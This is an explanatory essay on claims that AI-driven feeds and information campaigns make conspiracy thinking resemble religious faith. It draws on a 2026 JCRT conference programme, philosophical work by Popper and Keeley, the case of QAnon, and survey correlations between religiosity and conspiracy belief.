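# AI-driven information campaigns, conspiracy thinking and cognitive warfare

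## What is being claimed about AI, conspiracy thinking and faith?

A conspiracy theory explains events by the secret, coordinated action of powerful people with bad intentions, and some conspiracy theories are true. They can also closely resemble religious belief, with hidden powers, a coming reckoning and a small group said to know the truth. Some scholars of religion now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) and social media have pushed the two closer together. In 2026, the editors of the *Journal for Cultural and Religious Theory* (JCRT) wrote that AI, algorithmic media and strategic information campaigns not only deliver messages but also create digital settings "in which suspicion becomes faith-like and revelation is continual".

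The sentence comes from JCRT's *CFP* (2026), a call for papers that the editors posted on 22 April 2026 for "Religion, Politics, and Cognitive Warfare", an online conference that the journal organised with the University of Denver for 1 to 3 October. Cognitive warfare is a disputed term for attempts to gain advantage over an opponent by affecting how people perceive, reason and decide. Adam DJ Brett (2026), one of the panel chairs, described the theme more plainly in *This Week* as a fight over what counts as true and real.

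It seems fair to read the editors' sentence as a hypothesis, although they wrote it as a flat assertion. They gave no data for it, but a call for papers invites research and isn't expected to include data. Among six suggested topics later in the call, JCRT raises the same idea as a question, asking whether algorithmic systems work as "paranoid infrastructures", digital environments that reinforce particular patterns of attention and faith. The editors also exclude papers that promote a particular conspiracy theory, attack disliked groups or amount to advocacy.

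The programme, JCRT's *Religion, Politics, and Cognitive Warfare*, lists 49 papers in twelve panels, plus a keynote by Jason Ānanda Josephson Storm, a professor of religion at Williams College. Storm planned to start from a dark-web library of conspiracy tracts and mind-control manuals, a NATO statement that treats the human mind as a domain of war, and the TikTok "rabbit hole", and to trace their shared picture of the mind back to Cold War research. Raschke (2026) interviewed Storm before the keynote in *Genealogy, Enchantment, and the War for the Mind*. Storm's account in the interview centres on mid-century cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In this account, once scientists described thinking as information processing, a military could hope to manipulate it. This is a history of an idea, and its quality doesn't depend on whether social media feeds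 make people more suspicious.

Several presenters collected their own material. Aliona Ikonnikova read 54 questions, answers, comments and articles about AI on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and checked them against a list of eight ways people treat AI as sacred. She found seven, most often giving AI near-divine qualities or treating it as an authority. But she picked the posts for this purpose, so they don't show how common such talk is, and they are more about reverence for AI than suspicion of anyone. Leontii Zhivotovskii spent eighteen months among small esoteric groups in St Petersburg. No abstract in the programme describes measuring whether a feed, chatbot or campaign changed anyone's beliefs.

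JCRT said it would invite presenters to submit articles for peer review and possible inclusion in a special issue. As of 5 December 2026, it had not announced the issue or any proceedings on its news page.

### Foucault and Kristeva

The editors named two books as their starting points. One is *Lectures on the Will to Know*, which Michel Foucault, a French philosopher and historian, delivered in Paris in 1970 and 1971. He treated the desire for truth as something with a history. In his account, societies set up procedures for sorting true statements from false ones, such as those used in law courts, and these procedures carry power. The editors are interested in what they call "truth-selecting", where a group picks the facts that suit it, builds a rival order of knowledge from them and claims special access to what is really going on.

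Julia Kristeva, a psychoanalyst and literary theorist who works in France, argues in *This Incredible Need to Believe* that people need to believe before they have any religion to believe in. Dongfeng He, one of the speakers, uses her idea to explain why stories of the end times still have a hold on Americans even as churchgoing declines. Another speaker, Pyeong An Jang, argues that conspiracy theories give this need another outlet when religious and communal institutions no longer satisfy it.

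Jang's version can be tested. If conspiracy theories fill a space that religion has left, people who have drifted away from religious institutions should accept more of them than comparable people who stayed. Foucault's ideas are harder to turn into a prediction. His account of truth procedures covers courts, universities and academic journals as much as conspiracy forums, so it cannot by itself show that the forums' procedures are worse. Bilqees Faiz, a scholar of Islam in Pakistan, raised this difficulty in her abstract, asking whether anyone who follows Foucault can still name a stable criterion of truth. Both thinkers developed these ideas before generative AI existed, so the sentence's claim about machines needs other support, whatever they contribute to its claim about religion.

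### A power cut

The terms in this debate are easy to confuse, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a town loses electricity for six hours on the evening before a local election, and the power company blames a failed transformer. A nurse asks who inspected the transformer and whether she can see the report. A shopkeeper believes that the mayor's party cut the power to stop a rival's last rally. A retired teacher has heard nothing about the rally but assumes that somebody arranged the power cut, as he does about food prices, flu vaccines and the previous election.

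The nurse has a sensible question. The shopkeeper has a conspiracy belief, meaning he accepts one particular conspiracy theory. The teacher shows a conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect hidden plots. Psychologists measure this separately from belief in any single theory by asking people how far they agree with broad statements, such as that secret groups steer political decisions. A person can have the belief without the mentality. The shopkeeper, for example, may trust doctors, banks and the national government. His belief about the mayor may also be true.

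The shopkeeper's response to the inspection report matters too. If he reads that the insulation had burned through and drops his theory, he has corrected a mistake. If he decides that the party bought the inspector, his belief has become self-sealing, because he now counts evidence against it as evidence for it. Dirk Netter of Marburg University proposes testing any body of belief by whether it is open to correction, because official approval does not settle whether its holders can revise it. Katherine Harbord of Liverpool John Moores University applies a similar test to accusations against Israel. She argues that the gravity of an accusation does not show whether it is conspiratorial. She looks at several features together, including whether the accuser treats Jews, Israelis and Zionists as one hidden agent and whether the accuser resists every correction.

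In real cases, it is harder for an outsider to tell where a question like the nurse's ends and a belief like the shopkeeper's begins. Anton Piyarathne studies Sri Lanka after the Easter Sunday bombings of 2019, in which an Islamist group struck three churches and three luxury hotels. The authorities were so slow to reach an account the public would accept that "who really did it?" became part of everyday talk, and politicians exploited the delay. Many Sri Lankans suspect a mastermind above the group's leader.

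Suppose officials in a neighbouring country make a video in which an engineer at the town's power company confesses. They use generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned from very large sets of examples. The video is disinformation, false or misleading material that people spread to deceive others. The nurse's cousin, who believes the video and passes it on, spreads misinformation, a broader term that covers false or misleading material whether or not anyone intends to deceive. If the officials also run fifty accounts that pose as townspeople and push the story, they are conducting an information campaign, an organised and often covert effort to change what a public believes or does. The teacher sees the video in an algorithmic feed, a stream of posts that software chooses and orders for each user by predicting what that user will respond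 to. The software can do this without anyone at the company that runs the feed knowing about the power cut.

### Four claims in one sentence

The editors' sentence packs together at least four claims:

1. Conspiracy thinking has the structure of religious faith.
2. Algorithmic feeds and AI systems strengthen it.
3. People who run information campaigns exploit it.
4. The effects are large.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A historian may agree that conspiracy thinking resembles religion but think the worry about feeds is overblown. A campaign can also exploit suspicion that has nothing to do with religion.

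Testing whether conspiracy thinking resembles religion requires comparing it with other strong convictions. JCRT listed the features to look for: faith in hidden powers, a division of the world into good and evil, the expectation of an apocalypse, and a struggle over who has access to revelation. Researchers can look for these in texts, in interviews and in the lives of conspiracy groups. Finding them is not enough, because wartime propaganda and ordinary party politics also divide the world into good and evil. The resemblance is informative only if the features appear more often, or fit together more tightly, in conspiracy thinking than in other strong convictions. Whether religious people accept more conspiracy theories than others do is a separate question that surveys can address.

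The speakers also disagreed about what "faith-like" means. If it means "closed to evidence", it underrates religion. Shahid Hussain and Sahar Rajper point out that classical Islamic law gave hearsay little or no weight and suspended the fixed punishments wherever a reasonable doubt remained, a far stricter standard than that of the online mobs who now act on blasphemy rumours in South Asia. Patrick Horn, an independent scholar, calls conspiracy culture "counterfeit gnosis" (gnosis being secret, saving knowledge). He thinks it keeps the thrill of revelation but has lost the long training and accountability to a community that used to correct bad inferences. Jang says much the same of prophecy. For these speakers, conspiracy thinking resembles religion without these checks, which is a narrower claim than the one in the call.

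Adam Darlage, a historian of Christianity at Oakton College, gives the programme's fullest account of how feeds and AI could lead to conspiracy belief. He argues that religious communities have tested claims to revelation slowly, through inherited texts, authorities and shared interpretation, whereas a feed or chatbot responds at once to the user's own interests and assumptions. The user therefore meets a confirming interpretation before any rival appears, and settles on it. If this happens often enough, he argues, suspicion changes from a hypothesis into an outlook. Darlage also cautions, as the editors' sentence does not, that none of this means AI must produce conspiracy belief or that what an algorithm delivers is equivalent to revelation.

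His argument describes what could happen. To test it, researchers would need to change what people see, ideally by randomly assigning them to different feeds or chatbots, and then compare their beliefs. Finding that heavy users are more suspicious would not be enough, because the retired teacher was suspicious before he opened the app, and the software may only have responded to that. Zohreh Ghaderi, a researcher in Tehran, borrows a distinction from classical Islamic logic between simple ignorance, where a person does not know something, and compound ignorance, where he also feels sure that he does. She thinks feeds produce the second kind by constantly confirming what people believe, even when nobody is lying. If so, an experiment that counts only false beliefs would miss the damage, and researchers should also record how certain people are and how readily they change their minds.

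The best evidence that campaigns exploit suspicion is leaked plans, court filings and platform records that tie a set of accounts to one operator, because the claim is about what organisers do and intend. Dennis Sullivan, who runs a research group called the Astraea Initiative, thinks observers can also tell a manufactured movement from a home-grown one by how fast the belief forms, how closely its sources coordinate and whom the messages target. Speed seems the weakest of these signs, since true and shocking stories also spread fast. Sullivan thinks one of his cases, the "Narva People's Republic" operation in Estonia, was aimed more at Western media than at the people of Narva. Organisers could consider such an operation a success if foreign reporters wrote about it, even if no residents changed their minds.

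The call is vaguest about the size of the effect, on which most of the alarm depends. The standard measure is the persuasion effect, the average change in belief that a message causes, compared with people who did not receive it. Suppose 1,000 townspeople see the fake confession and 120 of them believe in the plot, while 100 of 1,000 similar people who never saw it also believe in it. The video accounts for about 20 believers, or two percentage points, so counting views or all believers would greatly overstate its effect. Whether two points is large depends on how long the change lasts, whether anyone acts on it and how many people saw the video. An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people, who may be the ones who go to the power station with a crowbar.

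Darlage would probably object that this measures the wrong thing, because he argues that cognitive warfare works mainly by rushing people to a settled judgement and only secondarily by getting them to accept particular falsehoods. That may be right, but it still has testable consequences. People in such settings should consider fewer explanations, decide sooner and revise their judgements less than people outside them. If the change has reached whole societies, conspiracy mentality should also be higher now than before feeds became common. If a defender also dismissed contrary results on all of these points, no evidence could count against the claim.

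## In what ways does conspiracy thinking resemble religious faith?

The comparison is much older than social media. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, pointed out that in Homer the gods' secret plots decide what happens at Troy. He thought that people who had given up such gods kept explaining events in the same way, but with powerful groups of people in the gods' place. He called this the "conspiracy theory of society", and Hesse and Weidemann (2025), in *Conspiracy Theories and Religious Worldviews*, report that he regarded it as a secular form of religious superstition.

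Popper criticized conspiracy thinkers for assuming that whatever happens in society happens because somebody wanted it to. His counterexample was a man who urgently needs to buy a house. The man doesn't want to raise prices in the district, but adding one more buyer tends to raise them. Popper believed that much of social life works like this, so there may be nobody who planned a slump or a shortage.

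The American philosopher Brian Keeley (1999) similarly described conspiracy theorists, in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, as some of "the last believers in an ordered universe". Earlier generations believed that God kept events in order. Conspiracy theorists also believe that somebody controls events, but think that "the wrong folks are at the helm". Keeley himself thinks a modern economy or electorate contains too many people with too many aims for any small group to control. He takes no pleasure in this conclusion, because it seems to leave an absurd world in which a lone gunman can change the course of events.

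*The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, a 1964 essay by the historian Richard Hofstadter, describes a view, common among sane people, that treats one vast plot as the driving force of history. Hofstadter wrote that spokesmen for this view think in apocalyptic terms. One of the essay's critics, the German scholar of American culture Michael Butter, argues that it completed a change of attitude among intellectuals, who had begun in the 1930s to treat conspiracy theories as a kind of illness. Before then, respectable politicians and scholars had used them without embarrassment.

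In *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Barkun identified three principles of conspiracy thinking: nothing happens by accident, nothing is as it seems, and everything is connected. A Christian who believes in divine providence could accept the first and perhaps the third. The second is closer to ancient Gnosticism, which held that the visible world is a deception, than to mainstream Christianity. Barkun also used the term "stigmatized knowledge" for claims whose believers take rejection by official institutions as a sign of truth. If a health agency bans a cure, for instance, believers see the ban as evidence that the cure works.

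In 2011 Charlotte Ward and David Voas used the name "conspirituality" for a mix of beliefs they had noticed online. It combines the conviction that a secret group controls politics, or is trying to, with the New Age hope that humanity is about to awaken to a higher consciousness. Ward and Voas thought the mix was new and surprising because they associated older conspiracy culture with right-wing Christian men. Egil Asprem and Asbjørn Dyrendal, historians of religion, replied that it was neither, since esoteric spirituality and talk of hidden plots had long gone together. Some researchers now write of "algorithmic conspirituality", where the social media feed itself seems to deliver the message.

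In 2013, the social psychologists Bradley Franks, Adrian Bangerter and Martin Bauer described conspiracy theories as a "quasi-religious mentality". Their comparison is meant to explain how such theories stick, spread and move people to act together, and it leaves open whether the beliefs are reasonable. Keeley's *God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory* (2007) instead compares the reasoning behind supernatural explanations with the reasoning behind secular conspiracy theories. He returned to the subject in *Is a belief in providence the same as a belief in conspiracy?* (2018). A God who works behind the scenes to carry out a plan that nobody else can read sounds a little like a conspirator. But Keeley has also pointed out that a conspiracy needs more than one member, which complicates the comparison with a single God.

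### Five points of comparison

People who compare conspiracy thinking and religious faith as outlooks usually point to five shared features: hidden agents, a world split into good and evil, revelation to insiders, an experience of awakening, and an expected reckoning. Conspiracy theories can also circulate inside a religion or be about one. The eighteenth-century German scholar Hermann Samuel Reimarus, for example, held that the apostles invented the resurrection. Such theories do not show that conspiracy thinking itself resembles faith.

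After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, some people said that a vengeful God had sent it, while others said that the American, Israeli or Indian government had caused it by setting off nuclear weapons under the sea. The psychologists Michael Wood and Karen Douglas use this case to show that religious and conspiracy explanations can both replace a natural cause, here the movement of tectonic plates, with somebody's intention. Evolution may have left humans prone to inferring intention, because mistaking the wind for a predator was much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for the wind.

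Hesse and Weidemann think the search for an agent is a more promising common feature than the main alternative, that religious believers and conspiracy theorists both see patterns in random noise. One set of experiments supported that alternative, but an earlier study had found no significant link between pattern perception and conspiracy belief. Scientists also look for patterns. However, the hidden agents in conspiracy theories differ from gods in an important way. Keeley notes that conspirators hide because they are too weak to act openly without being stopped. An almighty God has no such reason to hide, and most religions want their god to be as widely known as possible.

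The historian Geoffrey Cubitt identified three marks of a conspiracy theory: intentionalism, the belief that somebody meant the event to happen; occultism, the belief that the truth is by nature concealed; and dualism, the division of the world into good and evil (Adleman, 2021, *Where We Go One, We Go All*). Apocalyptic religion divides the world in much the same way. But Christians and Muslims also look for evil in themselves and confess it, whereas conspiracy movements like QAnon place it in hidden forces outside the community of the true, according to Dirk Netter's paper on QAnon in JCRT's conference programme. Conspiracy thinking and religious faith can also conflict. Daniel Asara, a dean at one of Rome's pontifical universities, told the Deseret News in September 2026 that someone who trusts in providence but also thinks occult groups control his future may end up with a faith that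 is "purely defensive".

Conspiracy thinking resembles some religions in expecting a single hidden explanation for every event, but other religious traditions reject this kind of thinking. Jain philosophy teaches that every view of a thing is partial, and that it is an error to treat one view as the whole. Iqbal Akhtar of Florida International University argues that conspiracy thinking makes this error because it expects one explanation to account for everything.

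Toni Saarinen, a scholar of religion at the University of Helsinki, notes that apocalypticism is about revealing what lies beyond ordinary sight. Saarinen argues in *Apocalyptic Actors and Historical Trajectories in Mythic Discourse of Conspiracism* (2024) that conspiracy thinking likewise assumes a hidden reality that skilled interpretation can uncover. Kajetan Kowalik, a doctoral student in Kraków, finds the same assumption in how people imagine the anonymous parts of the internet as an iceberg whose lower levels hold the deeper truths.

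Conspiracy theories differ from religious faith in how people support their claims, and in this respect they look more like amateur research than scripture. A prophet says that God told him, while the author of a conspiracy theory usually says that documents prove it. Jodi Dean, a political theorist whom Adleman discusses, described the movement that blames the American government for the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a double of university scholarship, with a great many facts but no institution to vouch for them. Even the two Christian authors in Saarinen's study, David Allen Rivera and James Perloff, support the Bible with news reports, government papers and fringe science.

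The resemblance that conspiracy believers would recognise most readily may be the experience of awakening. Jeremy Boreing, a former chief executive of the American conservative media company The Daily Wire, has described listening to a podcast about 11 September and feeling drawn to the idea that the attacks were an inside job. "It felt like scales falling from my eyes," he said in a video that the Deseret News quoted. The image comes from the conversion of Paul in the Acts of the Apostles. Jonathan Abernethy-Barkley, who has a doctorate from King's College London, argues that people who tell such stories use the structure of a conversion narrative, from blindness to insight, and come to treat suspicion as a virtue.

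Religions, however, normally require something of new converts, such as accepting baptism, keeping a fast, giving up alcohol or satisfying an elder that they are ready. A person can come to believe in a conspiracy without changing anything except what they read. The similarity between stories of religious conversion and stories of discovering a conspiracy is also weak evidence by itself, because people who leave a political party or a bad marriage often tell their stories in the same way.

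Finally, some conspiracy thinking resembles religious faith in expecting a reckoning. Saarinen compared two Christian conspiracy books with three New Age films, all from the 2010s, and in all five a coming cataclysm will change the course of history. In the Christian books, society decays until the Antichrist rises and Christ returns. The films predict a happier upheaval. But Saarinen picked the five because they share this expectation, so they can't show how common it is. Many conspiracy theories have no such ending. Somebody who thinks that a US Navy missile brought down TWA Flight 800 in 1996 is probably hoping for an honest inquiry. Keeley suggests that many theorists hope exposure will defeat the plot, as the reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein helped to defeat Richard Nixon's cover-up of the Watergate burglary. That hope doesn't depend on divine intervention. Secular people also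 have their own apocalypses, and Saarinen mentions nuclear war and climate collapse.

### How a theory absorbs a contrary finding

Conspiracy theorists and religious believers both have a reputation for being impossible to refute. Keeley shows how this happens with the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people. A jury convicted Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran angry about the deadly federal raid on a religious community at Waco, Texas, in 1993. The official account, according to which McVeigh and a few associates planned the attack in secret, was itself a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense.

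According to a popular rival theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) had been watching the bombers and hoped to improve the bureau's image with a dramatic last-minute arrest. They lost track of the group, then hid their failure by blaming McVeigh, a minor figure in the plot. The theory grew out of what Keeley calls errant data, which are facts or reports that the official account does not explain or that seem to contradict it. Early news reports said that the bureau had received a warning, and people claimed that none of its staff were in the building. Police never caught "John Doe #2", a second suspect shown in their sketches. McVeigh also drove off in a car without number plates, which seemed odd for a mastermind.

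From there the theory grows in stages:

1. The believer notices that officials have little to say about the loose ends. He decides that they cannot be so blind, so they must be hiding something. At this stage the plot involves a few BATF agents and their superiors.
2. The FBI and other agencies investigate and report no BATF plot. This is the contrary finding. The believer could drop the theory here, or at least trust it less, but he concludes that the FBI has joined the cover-up.
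3. Reporters, who compete for scoops and would love this one, fail to publish it. He adds them to the plot.
4. From now on, each new piece of evidence for the official account shows him how badly "They" want the public to believe it.

The believer has now made his theory self-sealing, but each step adds people who must keep quiet. Keeley argues that the theory should become less believable as the number of alleged liars grows. Suppose each person in a plot has a 99% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, independently of the others. Ten plotters then have about a 90% chance of staying hidden, and 300 have about a 5% chance. Real plotters are not independent of one another, and many may know only a small part of the secret, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

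Keeley doesn't think the believer's initial suspicion is silly. Physicists can assume that neutrinos aren't trying to avoid detection, but someone investigating a government can't assume the same of officials. Nixon did divert investigators, and anyone who had abandoned the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence would have abandoned a true one. Keeley therefore rejects the usual complaint that conspiracy theories are bad because nobody can falsify them. He thinks believers go wrong when they keep widening their distrust without finding positive evidence. Holocaust denial is his extreme case. He cites the writer Robert Anton Wilson, who observed that people able to fake six million deaths could fake anything, so a denier has little reason to believe that the Second World War took place. Keeley also thinks conspiracy theorists give loose ends too much weight. Some observations will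 always be wrong, so even the best explanation won't fit all of them.

Some philosophers defend belief in God against the problem of suffering in a similar way. They argue that a being so far above us would have reasons we cannot see, so we should expect some suffering to look pointless. Like a conspiracy theory, this defence predicts that the evidence will look unfavourable. But it doesn't require the believer to think that more and more doctors, reporters and judges are lying, so it reduces his trust in other people much less.

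People who hold a self-sealing belief may be much less certain than they appear. Marielle Hesselink, a doctoral candidate at Heidelberg, studies women who say they have recovered memories of Satanic ritual abuse and mind control, and whose large online followings see them as living proof of a global plot. In their autobiographical writing, these women often doubt whether the memories are real. They explain the doubt as something their abusers planted in them, which makes the abusers seem even more powerful, but Hesselink finds that it never quite goes away.

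### QAnon

QAnon has become the standard case in this debate. In October 2017 an anonymous user of the online message board 4chan began posting as "Q" and claimed to be a government insider with a security clearance. Followers call the posts "drops". In the story that grew from them, Satan-worshipping Democrats and liberals abuse children, and Donald Trump is secretly working to bring them to justice on a coming day called "the Storm". QAnon has all five features: a hidden cabal, a cosmic struggle between good and evil, a source with secret knowledge, followers who talk about waking up, and a day of judgement.

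The drops were often short and cryptic, so followers worked out their meaning together. Netter compares this to lay people interpreting a sacred text. Followers kept rereading the drops long after the events that prompted them. When a grand jury indicted Trump in March 2023, many influencers and believers went back to drops from 2018, 2019 and 2020 to see how the indictment fitted, according to *QAnon as a New Religious Movement* by Marc-André Argentino, a Canadian researcher on extremism. A Christian who searches the Book of Daniel for references to the latest war in the Middle East is doing something quite similar.

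In *QAnon*, Argentino (2025) finds QAnon closer to a new religious movement than to a conspiracy theory. He divides its history into "proto", "canonical" and "apocryphal" stages, terms from the study of scripture, and calls it a hyper-real religion, a sociologist's term for a faith that people assemble largely out of popular culture. *'Stand against the wiles of the Devil'* (2024) adds evidence from religious images in QAnon circles that present current politics as an end-time battle between QAnon's followers and the devil.

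But QAnon also lacks much of what a religion usually has. Sociologists often look for believing, belonging and behaving. QAnon has the beliefs, but belonging is harder to find, because there is no membership roll, no congregation and nobody with the authority to say who is in. Argentino himself explains in *How Do You Join QAnon?* that the movement has no vetting or initiation, and that people join by taking part. Followers decode posts, argue and sometimes march, but they have no clergy and no rites of their own for births, marriages or deaths. Netter, who also uses the label "hyperreal religion", agrees that QAnon lacks important features of religious movements.

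The main alternative is to see QAnon as a political movement that borrows religious language. The demons that followers describe on their forums tend to be in powerful institutions, such as Congress, Hollywood, the Vatican or the British royal family. Followers often add religious language late in an argument to help justify a political conclusion they have already reached. This reading also puts QAnon in a long line of American movements against immigrants, Catholics and Jews. It seems to describe the content of most posts better than Argentino's reading does, though Argentino's better explains how followers read the drops.

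The movement may also be less spontaneous than either account suggests. Dilley, Welna and Foster (2021), in *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare*, examined accounts that promoted QAnon between August 2020 and January 2021 and found large-scale coordination that points to astroturfing, where organisers pose as independent citizens. They also found that the promoters' networks overlapped with accounts devoted to New Age and occult themes. Because they deliberately chose influential or suspect accounts, their results don't show what share of QAnon was organised. Organisers may have supplied some of the religious imagery because it attracts attention, but the people who responded to it could still have been sincere.

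### Prophets, training and correction

Religions have had to deal with false revelation for thousands of years, and several speakers in JCRT's programme use that experience to distinguish faith from conspiracy thinking. Pyeong An Jang, a doctoral candidate at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, draws five conditions for genuine prophecy from the Bible. The prophet effaces himself, the community weighs his words, he accepts correction, he continues a tradition, and his message aims to transform the community. The list is based on the rule in Deuteronomy 18 that if a prophet's prediction fails, God did not send it, and on Paul's instruction to the Corinthians to let two or three prophets speak and the others judge.

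By these standards Q did badly from the start. One of the first drops announced that Hillary Clinton would be arrested on 30 October 2017. She was not, which would have been enough to discredit Q under the rule in Deuteronomy. The condition about the community gives a less obvious result. QAnon followers constantly weighed the drops together, but they mostly discussed what Q meant and seldom whether Q was genuine. The last condition seems to me the most useful of the five, though it needs careful wording. Jeremiah chiefly accused his own people, whereas Q told followers about the crimes of others.

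Jang concludes that conspiracy theorists adopt the form of prophecy but dismantle the relationships that kept it honest. In particular, they lose what Jang calls the "resistant other", an independent person who can interrupt their interpretation and make them reconsider.

One problem with this comparison is that it sets religion at its best beside conspiracy thinking at its worst. Medieval Christianity had every check on Jang's list, including clergy, inherited texts and rules of evidence, yet a highly self-sealing conspiracy theory still developed within it, accusing Jews of murdering children for ritual purposes. Pope Innocent IV rejected the accusation in 1247, but it survived for centuries. Katherine Harbord, who studies this "blood libel", treats it as a way of interpreting events that people later carried into secular politics. In her account, they take any suffering as proof of a hidden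 Jewish purpose and treat contrary evidence as further concealment.

Netter's test of whether believers can revise their views avoids this problem because it doesn't favour religion. The blood libel and QAnon both fail. A reporter who suspected Nixon in 1972 but would have dropped the story if the money trail had led nowhere passes. Some religious beliefs and some conspiracy theories pass the test, and others of each kind fail. But openness to correction is hard to observe from outside and comes in degrees. Many religious people would revise their view of a particular miracle but not of God's existence, and it isn't obvious which of the two should count.

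Patrick Horn, who calls conspiracy culture "counterfeit gnosis", draws the line by formation, the long discipline that makes a person fit to interpret, more than by the content of the person's beliefs. He says people can't acquire it just by deciding to, so they must learn it in communities that already practise it. This explains why giving someone better facts so often fails. But training can also make people worse. Krushna Dande's paper for the same conference concerns Miguel Serrano, a Chilean diplomat and author of mystical books who presented himself as an initiate. Serrano taught that Hitler had escaped by UFO into a hollow earth to continue a cosmic war. If his account of his initiation was true, formation did not correct him, which suggests that Horn also needs something like Netter's criterion.

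### Objections to the comparison

One complaint is that the comparison uses the word "religion" so broadly that it could fit anything. Football supporters have sacred colours, hated enemies and hopes of a final victory, and Marxists have a hidden force in history and a coming revolution. If these count as religious, then calling conspiracy thinking religious means little more than that people hold it strongly. The best reply is to limit the comparison to cases where conspiracy authors borrow from a particular religious tradition, as when they quote the Book of Revelation and expect the Antichrist, because historians can trace the borrowing. This narrower comparison fits Rivera and Perloff, and partly fits QAnon, but it doesn't fit somebody who thinks that carmakers destroyed the Los Angeles tramways.

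Other critics find the comparison insulting to both religious believers and people who suspect conspiracies. Popper used religion as a term of abuse when he called conspiracy theories superstition. People who suspect a plot may also feel insulted, because calling their view a religion lets others avoid answering their argument. The Deseret News article cites Jack Bratich, a media scholar at Rutgers University, who has shown how people use the label "conspiracy theory" to police public debate and dismiss concerns. It also points out that "secret combinations" are a central theme of the Book of Mormon, so an interest in hidden plots is not foreign to the faith of its Latter-day Saint readers. Hesse and Weidemann accept much of the likeness, but argue that conspiracy theories should not be dismissed as a class, and that the likeness therefore gives no reason to dismiss religious worldviews as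 a class either. In their view, each theory or worldview should be judged on its own evidence.

In 1999, Keeley listed the typical features of conspiracy theories that people ought not to believe. They contradict an official account, assume wicked intentions, link seemingly unrelated events, concern well-kept secrets, and rely on errant data. He then observed that Watergate, a real plot, fits the whole list. So does the Iran-Contra affair, another real plot, in which officials of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. He concluded that no set of criteria can separate warranted theories from unwarranted ones in advance.

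Another example comes from his own essay, which opens with a quiz of six popular conspiracy theories, including the claim that the US National Security Agency monitors and records all transatlantic communications. In 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden released documents showing that the agency and its British partner collected such traffic in bulk. A great many employees had kept quiet about it. "All" was an exaggeration, but the theory was much closer to the truth than most readers in 1999 would have guessed.

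Philosophers use the term particularism for the view that each conspiracy theory needs its own assessment. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, says this is now the dominant view in the field, but he disagrees with it. He thinks some initial suspicion of the whole class is fair, because a theorist can explain away almost any counterevidence by enlarging the plot. Keeley would probably agree that theorists can do this, but say that it becomes a serious fault only with time, as the excuses accumulate without more evidence for the theory.

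Glenn Bezalel, another philosopher, thinks this sort of test does not apply to religions or conspiracy theories, because both work as what R. M. Hare called "bliks". In a debate about religion in the 1950s, Hare imagined a student convinced that all university teachers want to murder him. When his friends show him a kindly teacher, the student replies that the man is only being cunning. Hare called such a basic outlook a blik, and held that it shapes what a person will accept as an explanation. Hesse and Weidemann object that if Bezalel were right, critics would have no grounds for calling even the most preposterous examples unreasonable. The student's friends, however, could cite the years in which nobody has tried to kill him as evidence against his belief.

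## What do surveys show about religion, suspicion and conspiracy belief?

If conspiracy thinking resembles religious faith, surveys should find a relationship between the two, though it could be positive or negative. Pyeong An Jang argues that conspiracy theories meet a need that religion used to satisfy, which implies that religious people should accept fewer of them. Frenken, Bilewicz and Imhoff (2023), in *On the Relation Between Religiosity and the Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories*, call this the surrogate hypothesis. Their complement hypothesis predicts that religious people accept more conspiracy theories, because both kinds of belief appeal to the same habits of thought and the same political views.

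### How researchers measure suspicion

Researchers measure conspiracy belief by naming a plot and asking how far people accept it. Frenken and colleagues, for example, asked 500 Americans whether "the cure for cancer actually exists but is being suppressed". To measure conspiracy mentality, researchers use vaguer statements. A typical item from the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire is "There are secret organizations that have great influence on political decisions." People rate how much they agree with five such statements, and researchers average the answers.

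People can agree with the scale's general statements without being very suspicious. One Polish version, for example, includes the statement that many important things happen in the world without being reported. The scale is therefore better for comparing people than for counting conspiracy theorists.

Researchers express the relationship between two scores as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means that people who score high on one measure are no more or less likely than others to score high on the other. If researchers split a large sample into a more and a less religious half, and again into a more and a less conspiratorial half, a correlation of zero would mean that 50 of every 100 people in the more religious half were also in the more conspiratorial half. Assuming that both scores follow a bell curve, the number would be about 54 with a correlation of 0.14, 60 with 0.30,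 and 67 with 0.50.

### Religion and politics

Stasielowicz (2022) pooled 51 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.14 between how religious people are and how strongly they believe in conspiracy theories. Belief in pseudoscience had a much stronger correlation with conspiracy belief, at 0.46. Jedinger and Siegers (2024) report in *Religion, spirituality, and susceptibility to conspiracy theories* that the religious correlation in Stasielowicz's data was 0.22 where researchers had used several questions about religion and 0.10 where they had used only one. A single question measures religion crudely, which tends to weaken any correlation.

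Frenken and colleagues pooled a smaller set of studies and separated belief in specific conspiracy theories from conspiracy mentality. Religiosity had an average correlation of 0.18 with belief in specific theories (nine studies, 5,438 people) and 0.10 with conspiracy mentality (nine studies, 4,804 people). Individual results ranged from −0.10 to 0.32, so single studies could support either hypothesis.

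They then analysed larger surveys from three countries. In the Polish and American samples, religious people tended to be further to the right, as did people who accepted the conspiracy theories in the surveys. They therefore also estimated the correlation between religiosity and conspiracy belief among people with similar political views.

| Survey | Measure of suspicion | Correlation with religiosity | Same, allowing for politics |
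|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2012 (2,348 people) | Conspiracy mentality | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Poland 2013 (965) | Smolensk air crash theories | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Poland 2013 (965) | Theories about Jews | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Poland 2017 (1,019) | Theories about Jews | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Poland 2017 (1,019) | Conspiracy mentality | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| United States 2020 (8,280) | Conspiracy mentality | 0.15 | 0.05 |
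| United States 2020 (8,280) | Specific theories | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| United States 2021 (500) | Conspiracy mentality | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| United States 2021 (500) | Specific theories | 0.36 | 0.24 |

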